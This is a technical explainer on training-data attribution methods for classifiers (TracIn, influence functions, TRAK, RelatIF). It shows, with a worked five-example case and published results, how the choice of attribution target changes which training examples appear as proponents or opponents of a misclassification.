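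Anyone who sorts by the size of the score, ignoring its sign, would therefore find D at once with either loss. But many displays show only the top proponents. For the true-label loss, those are B and E, and D doesn't appear among them however long the list, because its score is negative. For the predicted-label loss, D is at the top. Someone who wants to see D while using the true-label loss has to look at the opponents. (Whether to relabel D, remove it or leave it alone is a separate question.)

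### The ordinary cat and the dog-like horse break the reversal

From strongest proponent to strongest opponent, the true-label loss ranks the examples B, E, C, A, D, and the predicted-label loss ranks them D, A, C, B, E. The second list is the reverse of the first, except that B and E are swapped. B, the ordinary cat, is the strongest proponent of "cat", but E, the dog-like horse, is the strongest opponent of "dog".

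The weighted sum from the previous section explains the swap. Each true-label score equals −2 times the score for the loss on "dog", minus a third of the score for the loss on "horse". The first term gives E 0.36 and B 0.32, which reverses the order of the predicted-label list. But E is also a strong proponent of "horse", with a score of 0.72 for the loss on that label, so the second term lowers its total by 0.24 to 0.12. B is a weak opponent of "horse", with a score of −0.06, so its total rises by 0.02 to 0.34.

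A step on E lowers the photo's dog logit by 0.4 and its cat logit by 0.1, and raises its horse logit by 0.5. A step on B lowers the dog logit by only 0.2 but raises the cat logit by 0.3. So even with only three classes and five training examples, the example that most lowers the logit of the wrong class, dog, is E, while the one that most raises the logit of the correct class, cat, is B.

### The ordinary horse opposes both classes

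C scores −0.03 for both losses. A step on it raises the photo's horse logit by 0.2 and lowers the dog and cat logits by 0.1 each, so dog and cat both lose a little probability to horse. The gap between the dog and cat logits doesn't change, so C's margin score is zero. C is irrelevant to why the model chose dog over cat, and only the margin gives it a score of zero.

The dog logit makes C look more important than it is. C's score is a seventh of D's for the dog logit, but only about a sixteenth of D's for the predicted-label loss. C lowers both the dog and cat logits by 0.1, and the dog logit reflects only the first change. When the softmax turns the logits into probabilities, the drop in the cat logit partly offsets the drop in the dog logit.

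With these five examples, the dog logit gives the same order as the predicted-label loss, and the margin gives the exact reverse of the order for the true-label loss. Neither relationship holds in general. The second fails, for example, with a horse photo whose probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and a dog photo whose probabilities are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. For the true-label loss, the horse scores −0.09 and the dog −0.05. The horse opposes "cat" more strongly, so it comes first in the reversed order. For the margin, the horse scores 0 and the dog 0.08, so the dog comes first.

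### What happens when some examples resemble the photo more

In a real dataset, the training examples would not all be equally similar to the photo. Each example's feature similarity multiplies its scores for all the targets by the same number. If B were three times as similar to the photo as the others, its true-label score would be 1.02, replacing D's as the largest in size. Its score for the predicted-label loss would also triple, to −0.48, which is slightly larger in size than D's 0.47. As long as the similarity is positive, changing it doesn't affect the signs of an example's scores or the ratio between its scores for two targets.

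The similarity can't be negative in many networks, because the last hidden layer ends in a ReLU, an operation that replaces negative values with zero. In such a network the sign of a last-layer score depends only on the residuals, which makes it possible to see what a training example's label settles in advance. Write $q$ for the model's probabilities on the query and $r$ for its probabilities on a training example labeled $y$. For the query's loss on class $k$, multiplying out the two residuals gives

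$$(q - e_k)\cdot(r - e_y) = q \cdot r - q_y - r_k + [y = k]$$

where the last term is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise.

Take the loss on "cat". If the training example also has the label "cat", the score can be rewritten as

$$(1 - q_{\text{cat}})(1 - r_{\text{cat}}) + q_{\text{dog}}\,r_{\text{dog}} + q_{\text{horse}}\,r_{\text{horse}}$$

which can't be negative. So no training example labeled with the correct class can be an opponent of it.

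If the training example is labeled "dog", the score is $q \cdot r - 0.6 - r_{\text{cat}}$. The product $q \cdot r$ is an average of the photo's three probabilities, weighted by $r$, so it can't exceed the largest of them, 0.6. The score is therefore never positive, so no example labeled with the class the model wrongly chose can be a proponent of the correct class, whatever its picture shows.

A third label leaves the sign open. For a training example labeled "horse", the score for the loss on "cat" simplifies to

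$$0.5\,r_{\text{dog}} - 0.8\,r_{\text{cat}}$$

A horse photo therefore supports "cat" when the model gives it more than 1.6 times as much probability for dog as for cat. E meets this condition, with 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for cat, but C does not, with 0.1 for each. Training on a photo that looks like a dog but isn't one makes the model less likely to predict "dog", which helps with the cat photo because the model misclassifies it as a dog. For the loss on "dog", the score of a horse photo is $0.2\,r_{\text{cat}} - 0.5\,r_{\text{dog}}$, so a horse photo would support the wrong answer if the model gave it more than 2.5 times as much probability for cat as for dog.

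These signs hold for the last layer at one checkpoint. TracIn sums over several checkpoints, and the photo's most probable class may have been different at an earlier one, so the statement about examples labeled "dog" may be false for the sum. The statement about examples labeled "cat" remains true because it doesn't depend on the model's prediction. Including earlier layers, or the inverse Hessian used in influence functions, can make both statements false.

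### Published errors traced from the correct label

Pruthi and colleagues applied TracIn to the last layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photos in 1,000 classes. They show three proponents and three opponents for each of five test images. The model misclassified one of the five, a microphone that it labeled a band-aid. The top proponents for that image are microphones of a different style, so the target was the loss on the correct label, "microphone". The loss on "band-aid" would have brought up band-aids instead.

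Because the styles don't match, the paper suggests that adding training images closer to the test image might fix the error. This is a reasonable guess, but the paper offers it as a "quick observation" in a section that it says isn't an evaluation. The proponents show only that the training set has microphones that help, though not very similar ones. Training examples that pushed the model towards "band-aid" would appear among the opponents, if they appear at all.

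Before showing these images, Pruthi and colleagues removed every training example that the model misclassified. Such examples have large residuals, so they appear as strong proponents or opponents of many unrelated queries and make the lists less informative. The same filter would remove D from the running case, because the model leans towards "cat" while the label is "dog". A, the ordinary dog, would then be the strongest opponent of "cat", with a score of −0.22, and nothing in the list would point to a bad label. The filter shows more clearly what the model has learned about a class, but it removes the examples most likely to be mislabelled. Barshan and colleagues found the same problem with influence functions and addressed it by dividing each score by a measure of the training example's overall effect on the model.

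For a misclassified automobile from CIFAR-10, Pruthi and colleagues again report that TracIn's proponents come from the correct class and are automobiles of a similar type. The proponents are the wrong list for learning why the model chose another class, because in a last-layer calculation like theirs, a training image labeled with the correct class can support only the correct answer.

In *TracIn*, a post on Google's AI blog, Liu and Pruthi (2021) take an image of a zucchini with a seatbelt across it and trace the loss on the label "zucchini" through training. As expected, pictures of zucchinis are proponents and pictures of seatbelts are opponents. Another proponent is an image labeled "sunglasses", which has nothing to do with zucchinis but shows a seatbelt. Liu and Pruthi explain that because this image contains a seatbelt but isn't labeled "seatbelt", it pushes the model to tell zucchinis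 and seatbelts apart.

The "sunglasses" image works the same way as E, the dog-like horse in the running case. E's label is neither the correct class nor the predicted one, and E supports "cat" because the model gives it some probability of being a dog, although it is labeled "horse". Likewise, the "sunglasses" image supports "zucchini" because the model gives it some probability of being a seatbelt. For this to happen, the formula for the sign requires the model to have given "seatbelt" a good deal of probability on the training image, and some on the query, at the checkpoints used. If the model had already given "sunglasses" nearly all the probability on the training image, the residual and the score would both have been close to zero.

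The post doesn't state the model's final prediction for the zucchini, so it may not be an error. The calculation is the same either way, because the true-label loss doesn't depend on which class the model predicted, but the interpretation of the list changes. If the model predicted "zucchini", the list explains the prediction. If it predicted "seatbelt", the list explains what little support the correct label had.

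### Published errors traced from the predicted label

Barshan and colleagues instead looked for the training images with the largest positive influence for the predicted label. Their model, a small convolutional network with 24,234 parameters trained on CIFAR-10, had classified a red truck as a car. Their method, RelatIF, returned red cars of similar shade and shape, and they infer that these cars led to the misclassification.

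The red cars are an easily understood answer to why the model said "car". With the loss on "truck" as the target, the top proponents would probably have been trucks, and the red cars would probably have become opponents. The last-layer rule would guarantee the cars' move, but Barshan and colleagues computed the scores over all the parameters, so here it is only a good guess. The red cars have the same effect on the model whichever target is used. But the figure shows only the five strongest proponents, so a reader would see the red cars when the target is the prediction and not when it is the loss on "truck".

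In another example, their model classified an image of a plane as a bird but also gave "plane" a high probability. They retrieved the top training examples for each label and compared the two sets by eye. They concluded that the plane examples resembled the image more, so a person checking the prediction could overrule it. They also suggest using the examples to choose further training images that might correct this kind of error.

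For the cat photo, this display would show D and A under "dog", and B and E under "cat". C would appear under neither, because it supports neither class. The second set adds information, but with few classes it adds less than it seems to, because a proponent of "dog" is usually also an opponent of "cat". Here it adds the horse E, which a display of proponents for the dog target would leave out because E is only an opponent under that target.

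A person can compare the images in the sets, as Barshan and colleagues do, but the sizes of the scores can't be compared directly across targets. D's 0.83 against "cat" and its 0.47 for "dog" measure changes in two different quantities, and the loss on "cat" has a longer gradient than the loss on "dog" whenever the model misclassifies the photo in this way.

### When "excitatory" means "opponent"

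The five examples can test the remark by Pruthi and colleagues that the representer method's excitatory and inhibitory examples swap roles when the query is misclassified. If training has fully converged, the dog-logit column of the table also lists the representer values for "dog", up to scale. A and D are excitatory for "dog" and are opponents of the loss on the true label, "cat". B and E are inhibitory for "dog" and are proponents of that loss. These four swap roles, but C doesn't, because it is inhibitory for "dog" and also an opponent of the "cat" loss.

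The remark also assumes that the representer values belong to the predicted class, but for antelopes that their model called deer, Yeh and colleagues used the values for the correct class, "antelope". Doing the same for the cat photo would mean using the cat logit, for which A to E score −0.15, 0.3, −0.1, −0.6 and −0.1. D is then both the strongest inhibitory example and the strongest opponent of the true-label loss, so the roles have not swapped. A and C are also inhibitory and opponents, and B is excitatory and a proponent. The exception this time is E, which is mildly inhibitory for "cat" but a proponent of the loss on "cat", because it lowers the dog logit more than the cat logit.

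An "inhibitory" example for a misclassified input may have helped or hurt the right answer, depending on which class's score the method decomposes. The four antelope images labeled as other animals were harmful, and the model classified one of them as a deer, the same mistake it made on the test images.

The difference matters when someone compares methods by eye. Pruthi and colleagues compared TracIn, representer points and influence functions on a handwritten 6 that the model misread. The representer method's opponents included a 5 and some 8s that didn't look much like the test image, while TracIn's opponents matched it almost pixel by pixel. If the representer list explains the wrongly chosen digit and the TracIn list explains the loss on "6", the two lists of opponents should differ even if both methods were perfect. For the cat photo, the examples that inhibit "dog" are B, C and E,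 and the opponents of the loss on "cat" are A, C and D, with only C in common. A fair comparison would have to use the same class and sign for every method.

### In software, the label passed with the query decides

In practice, the choice of target often comes down to one argument in a function call. Captum is an open-source library that implements attribution methods for models built with PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning framework. Its TracIn tutorial trains a small network on CIFAR-10 and asks for the ten strongest proponents and opponents of four test images. The code first works out the model's predicted labels and their probabilities, and also looks up the correct labels. It then calls the attribution function, `influence`, like this:

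`influence((test_examples_features, test_examples_true_labels), k=k, proponents=True)`

The tutorial uses the predicted labels only to print a caption above each image, not in this call. The model classified three of the four images correctly, a cat and two ships, so their correct and predicted labels are the same and the choice of label makes no difference. The fourth is a plane that the model classified as a ship with probability 0.64. Because the call contains the label "plane", the tutorial shows which training images support "plane", and the reader has to look for an explanation of "ship" among the opponents. The accompanying text discusses the cat but not the plane.

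Captum's *Influential Examples*, the reference page for these functions, specifies that the last element of the query batch holds the labels, as in the training data. The Captum source code computes the loss with those labels and takes its gradient, but it cannot check whether the labels are correct. Replacing `test_examples_true_labels` with `test_examples_predicted_labels` in the call would attribute the loss on "ship" instead. Nothing else would need to change, since the training examples keep their own labels.

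The tutorial's network applies a ReLU just before its last layer, so the sign rule holds. Every training image labeled "plane" gets a score of zero or more for the misclassified plane. Images with other labels can still be among the top ten, for the same reason as the "sunglasses" image. If the query were labeled "ship" instead, images labeled "ship" could never score below zero.

Captum also lets the user replace the query's loss with another function, using the `test_loss_fn` option. The reference page's example is a function that picks out the logit of one fixed class. One could attribute the dog logit this way, but the scores would have the wrong sign. The code multiplies the query's gradient by the training example's gradient, the feature similarity and the learning rate, and it doesn't add a minus sign for targets that a proponent should raise. With the plain dog logit as the target,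 the five examples A to E would get −0.2, 0.2, 0.1, −0.7 and 0.4. A request for proponents would return the dog-like horse first, although it did the most to lower the dog logit, and the mislabelled cat would be the top opponent. Passing minus the logit fixes this.

The same mistake is possible with the original TracIn code. *Implementation of Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, which introduces the code, says the technique works for losses, predictions and other differentiable metrics, but it defines proponents only as examples with positive scores proportional to the reduction in loss. Liu and Pruthi likewise describe switching from the loss to the prediction score as simply replacing one gradient with the other, and they recommend it for test examples that have no label. Replacing the gradient without changing the sign reverses the list. For an unlabeled input,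 one can instead compute the ordinary loss with the predicted label. This needs no sign change, and unlike the raw logit, the loss is not affected by shifts that leave the probabilities unchanged.

Each training example's margin score is its `influence` score computed with the predicted labels minus its score computed with the correct labels, so the margin doesn't need a custom function. This holds over any number of checkpoints.

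## Which target do attribution methods estimate most accurately?

Attribution scores may be more accurate for one target than for another. Researchers check their accuracy by retraining the model without some of the training examples and comparing the actual change in the target with the change predicted from the scores. Accuracy depends partly on how steeply the target responds to the model's logits, and that steepness varies with the model's confidence.

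### Confident predictions flatten the loss

If a dog-versus-cat classifier labels a cat photo "dog" with probability 0.99, the gradient of the loss with respect to the (dog, cat) logits is (−0.01, 0.01) for the predicted label and (0.99, −0.99) for the true label. Both gradients are multiples of (1, −1), but the predicted-label gradient is 99 times smaller. The predicted-label loss is saturated, meaning that it barely changes with the logits. Raising the dog logit by 1 lowers the predicted-label loss from 0.010 to 0.004 and raises the true-label loss from 4.61 to 5.60.

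For one query and one model, the true-label and predicted-label gradients are parallel, so saturation affects only the scale of the scores. Every training example's true-label score is −99 times its predicted-label score, so one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. Saturation starts to matter when someone adds scores with different scale factors.

Suppose we want to know which training examples lie behind a group of errors, so we add up each example's scores over all the misclassified queries. With two classes, the target gives each query the following weight in the total:

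| Probability of the wrong class | Predicted-label loss | True-label loss | Log-odds of either class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |

With the predicted-label loss, the hesitant error at 0.6 counts forty times as much as the confident one at 0.99. A total over many errors would therefore mostly describe the cases where the model was unsure. The true-label loss favours the confident errors, but only mildly, and the log-odds treat all three alike. (The gradients of the logits also vary in length from query to query, so even the log-odds don't guarantee each error an equal say.)

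The same weights apply to an average over several trained models. If one model gives dog a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.6, the second dominates the average score for the predicted-label loss. In TracIn, if the step sizes are equal, a checkpoint at which the model gave dog 0.5 counts fifty times as much as one at which it gave 0.99. This weighting suits TracIn's purpose of dividing up the total fall in the loss, because most of the fall happened while the model's confidence was still low. It is much less suitable for finding out what keeps the final prediction in place.

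Saturation also makes a first-order estimate worse at predicting large changes. Suppose a model labels a cat photo "dog", and leaving out a group of dog photos from training lowers the log-odds of "dog" by 4, taking its probability from 0.99 to 0.64. The loss on "dog", the predicted label, rises from 0.01 to 0.44. A first-order estimate multiplies the change in the log-odds by the slope at the starting point, 0.01, and predicts a rise of only 0.04. The loss on "cat", the true label, falls by 3.57, and the first-order estimate is a fall of 3.96, about a tenth too large. The estimate is more accurate for the true-label loss because, on a confident error, that loss is much closer to linear in the log-odds than the predicted-label loss.

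### The predicted label has to stay fixed

To explain a prediction with TracIn, one should use the same label at every checkpoint: the one predicted by the final model, whose error is under study. If the code recomputes the prediction at each checkpoint, the label could change partway through the sum.

Suppose the model from the running case gave the photo dog 0.3, cat 0.6 and horse 0.1 at an early checkpoint, and dog 0.6, cat 0.3 and horse 0.1 at the final one. For simplicity, suppose also that training example A, the ordinary dog, had the same residual at both. With the label "dog" throughout, A scores 0.235 at the early checkpoint and 0.13 at the final one, for a total of 0.365. If the code instead used the model's current prediction as the label, it would compute the loss on "cat" at the early checkpoint. A would score −0.115 there, and its total would be only 0.015. A would almost disappear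 from the list even though it pushed the model towards "dog" at both checkpoints.

The mixed total also isn't the change in any one quantity, because it adds part of the fall in the loss on "cat" to part of the fall in the loss on "dog". TracIn's guarantee that the scores add up to the drop in the query's loss therefore no longer holds.

The same applies to averages over several models. A second model trained on the same data from a different random starting point may classify the photo correctly. If attribution used each model's own predicted label, the average would mix explanations of "dog" and "cat".

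### Why TRAK uses the log-odds of the correct class

Park and colleagues chose the log-odds because they let a neural network be approximated by logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for two classes. In 1981, Pregibon published a formula that estimates how the output of a logistic regression changes when one training example is missing. The formula starts from the trained parameters, drops the example, and takes a single step of Newton's method towards the new minimum of the loss. TRAK applies it to a neural network by replacing the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters, where the gradient of the network's output on each example takes the place of the example's input features.

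With two classes, the model's single output is the logit, and the approximation is already a logistic regression. With more classes, one could set up a two-class problem for every pair, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes would produce about a million of them. TRAK instead uses the log-odds of the correct class against all the others combined. The cross-entropy loss has exactly the form of the logistic regression loss when written in terms of these log-odds, so one two-class problem is enough.

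This derivation requires the log-odds of each training example's own label, because training raised the probability of that label. For the query, it works equally well with the log-odds of an incorrect class, such as "dog" for the cat photo. Park and colleagues use the correct class for both training examples and queries because, they write, labels are always available, "even for test examples".

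In an appendix, they give a more general reason for using the log-odds. They say a good output function lets the linear approximation cover as much of the model as possible without covering too much. If it covers nothing, the single Newton step has to handle all the curvature in both the network and the loss. If it covers everything, including the loss, it works badly because the loss curves strongly as a function of the log-odds. In the example above, for example, the straight-line estimate of the change in the loss on "dog" was 0.04, and the true change was 0.43.

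Park and colleagues also cite earlier theoretical and experimental evidence that a linear function of which training examples are present predicts the log-odds well. Some of this evidence comes from datamodels, a method that trains thousands of models on random subsets of the training data and fits such a linear function directly. Datamodels used a slightly different target, the logit of the correct class minus that of the next highest class. If "next highest" means the highest of the other classes, then for a misclassified query this target is the predicted-versus-true margin with its sign reversed.

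TRAK's ablation experiments don't test this argument for the log-odds, because they don't replace the log-odds with the loss or the probability. They vary the size of the random projection, the number of models, the terms in the formula and the way of averaging.

Wang and colleagues remark in an appendix that some targets work better than others in practice. They use the negative log-odds of the correct class for most of their classifiers, the absolute error for regression, and the training loss for GPT-2. They give no figures for the alternatives, so their remark is useful as advice from people who have tried several targets, but it doesn't show how much the choice matters.

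The absolute error falls as the prediction approaches the true value and rises once the prediction has passed it, so a straight line fits it only while the prediction stays on one side. Suppose a house sold for 300,000 dollars and retrained models value it anywhere between 290,000 and 310,000. An absolute error of 5,000 could mean that a model valued the house too high or too low. The prediction itself would be an easier target for such a house.

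### The linear datamodeling score

To compare attribution methods, Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. It measures how well a method's scores predict the results of training on different subsets of the data. For one query, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training set, $S_1$ to $S_m$, all the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the value of the target, $f(\theta(S_j))$.
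3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it to get a predicted value, $g_j = \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i$, where $\tau_i$ is the score of training example $i$, signed so that a positive score raises the target.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the recorded values and the predicted values.

A method's LDS is its Spearman correlation averaged over many queries. The correlation compares only the order of the two lists, with 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. For example, suppose a method predicts 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 for four subsets, and the four retrained models give log-odds of 1.2, 0.1, 0.4 and −0.6. The second and third subsets have swapped places, so the correlation is 0.8.

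Park and colleagues used 100 random halves of the training set, trained five models on each half, and averaged the log-odds over the five. They did this for up to 2,000 queries per dataset. Wang and colleagues also used 100 random halves, with 100 queries, and fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-2 for that experiment alone. One reason to remove half the data at a time, even though the scores are for individual examples, is that the effect of removing a single example is very small compared with the random variation between training runs. According to Wang and colleagues, a stable estimate of that effect may take an extremely large number of runs.

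The LDS depends only on how the subsets are ranked, so it often can't distinguish between targets for the same class. Suppose each subset has one retrained model and the attribution scores come from one model. The probability, log-odds and loss for "dog" then rank the subsets in the same order, except that the loss reverses it. The rankings predicted from the attribution scores match in the same way, so all three targets get the same LDS, however curved the loss is. With two classes, the losses on "dog" and "cat" also get the same LDS, because the probability of one class determines the probability of the other.

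The equality no longer holds when several models share a subset and the researchers average their outputs. Suppose that two models trained on the first subset give "dog" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.2, while two models trained on the second both give it 0.7. The first subset looks better by average log-odds (1.60 versus 0.85), but the second looks better by average loss (0.36 versus 0.81). This happens because the 0.99 greatly raises the first subset's average log-odds, while the 0.2 greatly raises its average loss. Averaging the scores over several models can also make the results for the two targets differ, as can TRAK's final step of setting small scores to zero.

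So the argument for using the log-odds instead of the loss *of the same class* depends on what happens in averages. A first-order score for the loss may still badly misestimate the size of a change, as in the example with 0.04 and 0.43, but the LDS doesn't measure size.

### How accurate the methods are

For years, influence functions did poorly in tests of this kind on neural networks. Park and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.04 for Koh and Liang's version on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 for TracIn, compared with 0.27 for TRAK using 20 trained models.

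*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for the gap between influence scores and retraining. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, the influence formula for a neural network approximates the more local change described earlier, which keeps the parameters and outputs close to where training left them, rather than the effect of retraining without the example. Much of the disagreement comes from two assumptions behind the formula. One is that the second training run starts from the final parameters, when real retraining starts from scratch. The other is that training has reached a minimum.

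Both assumptions concern how far the parameters shift, which is calculated before the target comes in, so a better target can't fix them. According to Wang and colleagues, averaging over several trained models helps with the first, and methods that follow the course of training address the second.

Numerical error also caused some of the poor results. The product of the inverse Hessian and the query gradient is hard to compute, and Wang and colleagues show that computing it more accurately improves the scores considerably. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, their method raised the LDS of influence functions averaged over several models from 0.25 to 0.6 without changing the target.

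Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC computes the influence function exactly by running the chain rule backwards through every step of training. They also fix the starting point and the order of the data, so the scores have to predict how one particular model would have turned out with some examples missing. Ordinary tests compare the scores with new models trained from new random starting points, so some of the variation has nothing to do with the data and no attribution method can predict it. MAGIC's comparison is more relevant for explaining a misclassification, because one trained model made the error and another run might not.

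The published figures from 2025 and 2026 are hard to compare with one another or with TRAK's, because the targets, the datasets and the retraining procedures all differ:

| Work | Target | What the scores have to predict | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Log-odds of the correct class | Average of five new models trained on a random half of the data | 0.27 on CIFAR-10, 0.19 on ImageNet |
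| Wang and colleagues | Log-odds of the correct class, absolute error or loss | Average of new models trained on a random half of the data | About 0.5 in many settings, often 0.6 when averaged over models |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Loss on a test example | The same training run without a random 1% of the data | 0.96 on CIFAR-10, 0.97 on Gemma-2B |
| *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* | Loss on a validation example | The same training run with one example missing from one step | 0.09 to 0.84 |

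Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, to follow instructions. On the same tests, the best older method reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's accuracy falls as more of the data is removed, and is noticeably worse at 20%, because a first-order estimate is good only near the original training set. MAGIC also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the examples' weights, and some standard procedures don't.

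The table doesn't show that the loss is a better target than the log-odds. The highest figures are for the loss, but they come from MAGIC, which differs from the other methods in almost everything besides its target. MAGIC's test involves one deterministic model per subset, so the argument about rank order applies, and its figure for CIFAR-10 would be the same with the log-odds or the probability of the correct class as the target.

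MAGIC's running time does depend on the number of targets. Each backward run through training starts from the gradient of one target and takes three to five times as long as training the model once. Explaining both the prediction and the error for a query with several classes would take two such runs. Scores for the margin would not need a third run, because they are the difference between the two sets of scores.

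The last row of the table shows how much the training procedure matters even when the target stays the same. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* computes scores with a formula that follows AdamW, the optimizer that most modern models use. The paper correlates the scores of individual training examples with the effect of leaving each one out of a single training step, so its figures are not LDS values. For a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.09 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 0.79 at 0.00001. An older formula, which assumes plain gradient descent, got 0.02 and 0.53 on the same models.

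Park and colleagues did find that saturation clearly matters in one place, TRAK's factor of $1-p_i$ for each training example. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, dropping this factor lowered the LDS from 0.50 to 0.39.

### The tests mostly leave out the predicted class of an error

All four works in the table compute the target for the query's true label. When the model classifies the query correctly, this is also the predicted label, so the test covers both the prediction and the loss on the true label. When the model misclassifies the query, the target is still the log-odds of the correct class, so the test doesn't directly evaluate scores for the class the model chose.

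Errors are also usually a minority of the queries. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and the researchers pick queries at random, only about a tenth of the queries in the average LDS are errors, so a method could do badly on all of them and still have a good average. A good result for the correct class carries over to the predicted class when there are only two classes, at least for a single model. It may not when there are ten or a thousand, because the two query gradients can be nearly perpendicular when the model spreads its probability over several classes.

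Closing this gap would take little extra compute for anyone who already has the retrained models. Retraining takes far more compute than any other part of the LDS, and the same models can be used for any target. One would select the queries that the original model misclassified, hold its predicted label fixed, and compute the log-odds of that label under every retrained model. The attribution method would have to process one more gradient per query. Computing the LDS separately for the predicted class, the correct class and the margin would show which target the method estimates best on errors.

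Even then, the LDS tests something a little different from what the reader of an explanation needs, because it adds up thousands of scores per subset, while a person usually looks at the top five or ten training examples. Park and colleagues compared TRAK's scores for individual training examples with datamodel scores, which they treat as close to the best attainable. With 100 trained models, the rank correlation was only 0.26, though still higher than the 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn. Conversely, Wang and colleagues point out that a single very inaccurate score can ruin a method's LDS, since it enters the sum for every subset that contains the example.

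### The class-detection test depends on which label it uses

Some tests need no retraining. The Python toolkit *quanda* (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024) includes several of them, such as a class-detection test adapted from Hanawa and colleagues (2021). For each query, this test checks whether the highest-scoring training example has the same class as the query. The result is the share of queries for which the classes match. The idea is that training examples from the same class are more likely than others to help the model decide correctly.

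For a misclassified query, "the query's class" could mean either the correct class or the predicted one. The written description in Bareeva and colleagues refers to the correct class, but their example code uses the predicted one. The code computes the model's predicted label for each input, then passes it to the attribution method as the label to attribute and to the test as the label that the top training example should have.

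This is consistent, and it tests explanations of the prediction. Passing the correct labels in both places would also be consistent, but it would test explanations of the correct class's score. Published results for the test are comparable only if they used the same labels, so anyone citing them, including those of Hanawa and colleagues, should check which labels were used.

The test is meaningless on errors if we attribute the loss on the correct label but check the top training example against the predicted label. For the cat photo, the top proponent of the correct-label loss is B, which fails the test because its label is "cat" and the predicted label is "dog".

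Any other training set would give the same result under the conditions of the earlier sign rule, which are a last-layer TracIn score at one checkpoint and features that are never negative. No example with the predicted label can then have a positive score for the loss on the correct label. If any example has a positive score, the top one must therefore have a different label and fail the test. The failure comes from combining the loss on the correct label with a test for the predicted label, so a flawless attribution method would fail in the same way.

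Mixed labels can lower the result a lot. One of Bareeva and colleagues' image classifiers, trained on the Tiny ImageNet dataset, classified 56% of its test images correctly. For such a model, a last-layer score with mixed labels could reach at most 56% on the test, even if every list of proponents were perfect. A reader who didn't know about the labels might conclude that the method was wrong nearly half the time.

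The opposite mixture, attributing the predicted label and checking against the correct one, also fails for the cat photo. The score of an example labeled "cat" for the loss on "dog" works out as

$$-0.7\,r_{\text{dog}} - 0.2\,r_{\text{horse}}$$

where $r$ is the vector of probabilities that the model gives the training example. This can't be positive. In general, the failure is certain only if the correct class has the second-highest probability on the query. If a third class is ahead of it, an example with the correct label can be a proponent of the wrong prediction.

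Even with consistent labels, passing the class-detection test is weak evidence that a method finds the right examples. A rule that returned a random dog photo for every query labeled "dog" would get a perfect result without examining the model. For a last-layer score, much of the agreement follows from the formula, because examples with the attributed label can't score below zero. The test also depends only on the training label, so D, the mislabeled cat, counts as a correct top proponent of "dog". D is an important part of the reason for the prediction, but an ordinary dog photo with no effect on the error would also count as correct.

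Two other tests in the toolkit settle the choice of label in advance. In the first, Bareeva and colleagues added 200 sketches of pandas, all labeled "basketball", to the training set. The test measures whether a method ranks these sketches above the ordinary images. It uses only test sketches that the model labels "basketball", so the attributed label always matches the predicted label.

In the second test, they put a yellow box on a fifth of the pomegranate images to find out whether attribution can detect a model that relies on the box. Such a model might see a lemon with a yellow box and predict "pomegranate". The attribution method should then find the boxed pomegranates in the training set, which have the predicted label. A last-layer score for the loss on "pomegranate" ranks them among the proponents. For the loss on "lemon", it ranks them at the bottom, as opponents, so the same method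 would score very poorly on the test even though it had found exactly the right images.

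## Which target suits explaining a prediction to a person?

Suppose someone uploads the cat photo to an app, gets the answer "dog" and wants to know why. The strongest proponents for the predicted-label loss are the mislabelled cat and the ordinary dog. Both are labelled "dog" and pushed the model towards the answer the person is asking about. The strongest proponents for the loss on "cat" are the ordinary cat and the dog-like horse, which would only puzzle someone who has just read "dog".

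Attributing the predicted label is also more practical, because computing the true-label loss requires the correct label, which the app doesn't have in everyday use. For inputs without a label, Liu and Pruthi suggest attributing the prediction score instead of the loss. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) also starts from the loss and uses the model's output when there is no label. When the prediction is correct, the predicted label gives the same list as the true label would, so the app can use one rule for every photo without knowing which predictions are wrong.

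For a single model, the loss, the probability and the log-odds of "dog" all give the same list, so the app could use any of them. If the app averages over several models, the log-odds are safer, because the loss saturates.

### Why the strongest proponents can be poor explanations

Outliers and mislabelled examples can rank near the top for many unrelated queries, which is why Pruthi and colleagues removed misclassified training examples. They score highly because of how far they move the model, not because the direction is especially relevant to the query.

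Barshan and colleagues trained a small network to guess the language of origin of surnames, using 20,000 names from 18 languages. It correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The strongest proponents by ordinary influence scores included "Nasikan", "Bakai" and "Jugai", all Russian names that the model misclassified as Japanese. They may well have had a large effect, but a reader learns very little about "Vasyukov" from them. With their method, RelatIF, the top names included "Gasyukov", "Tsayukov" and "Haryukov", and all of them ended in "kov".

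### How RelatIF works

RelatIF limits how much the model may change. Barshan and colleagues ask which training example one should re-weight to change the query's loss the most, if the parameters may move only a small distance $\delta$. Giving example $z_i$ extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the parameters by $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\theta)$, so the limit on the distance becomes a limit on the weight:

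$$|\epsilon| \le \frac{\delta}{\|H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\theta)\|}$$

The query's loss changes by about $\epsilon$ times the influence score $S(z_i)$, ignoring the sign. The largest change that $z_i$ can cause within the limit is therefore $\delta\,|S(z_i)|$ divided by the same length. The distance $\delta$ is the same for every training example, so it doesn't affect the ranking. What remains is the relative influence:

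$$R(z_i) = \frac{S(z_i)}{\|H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\theta)\|}$$

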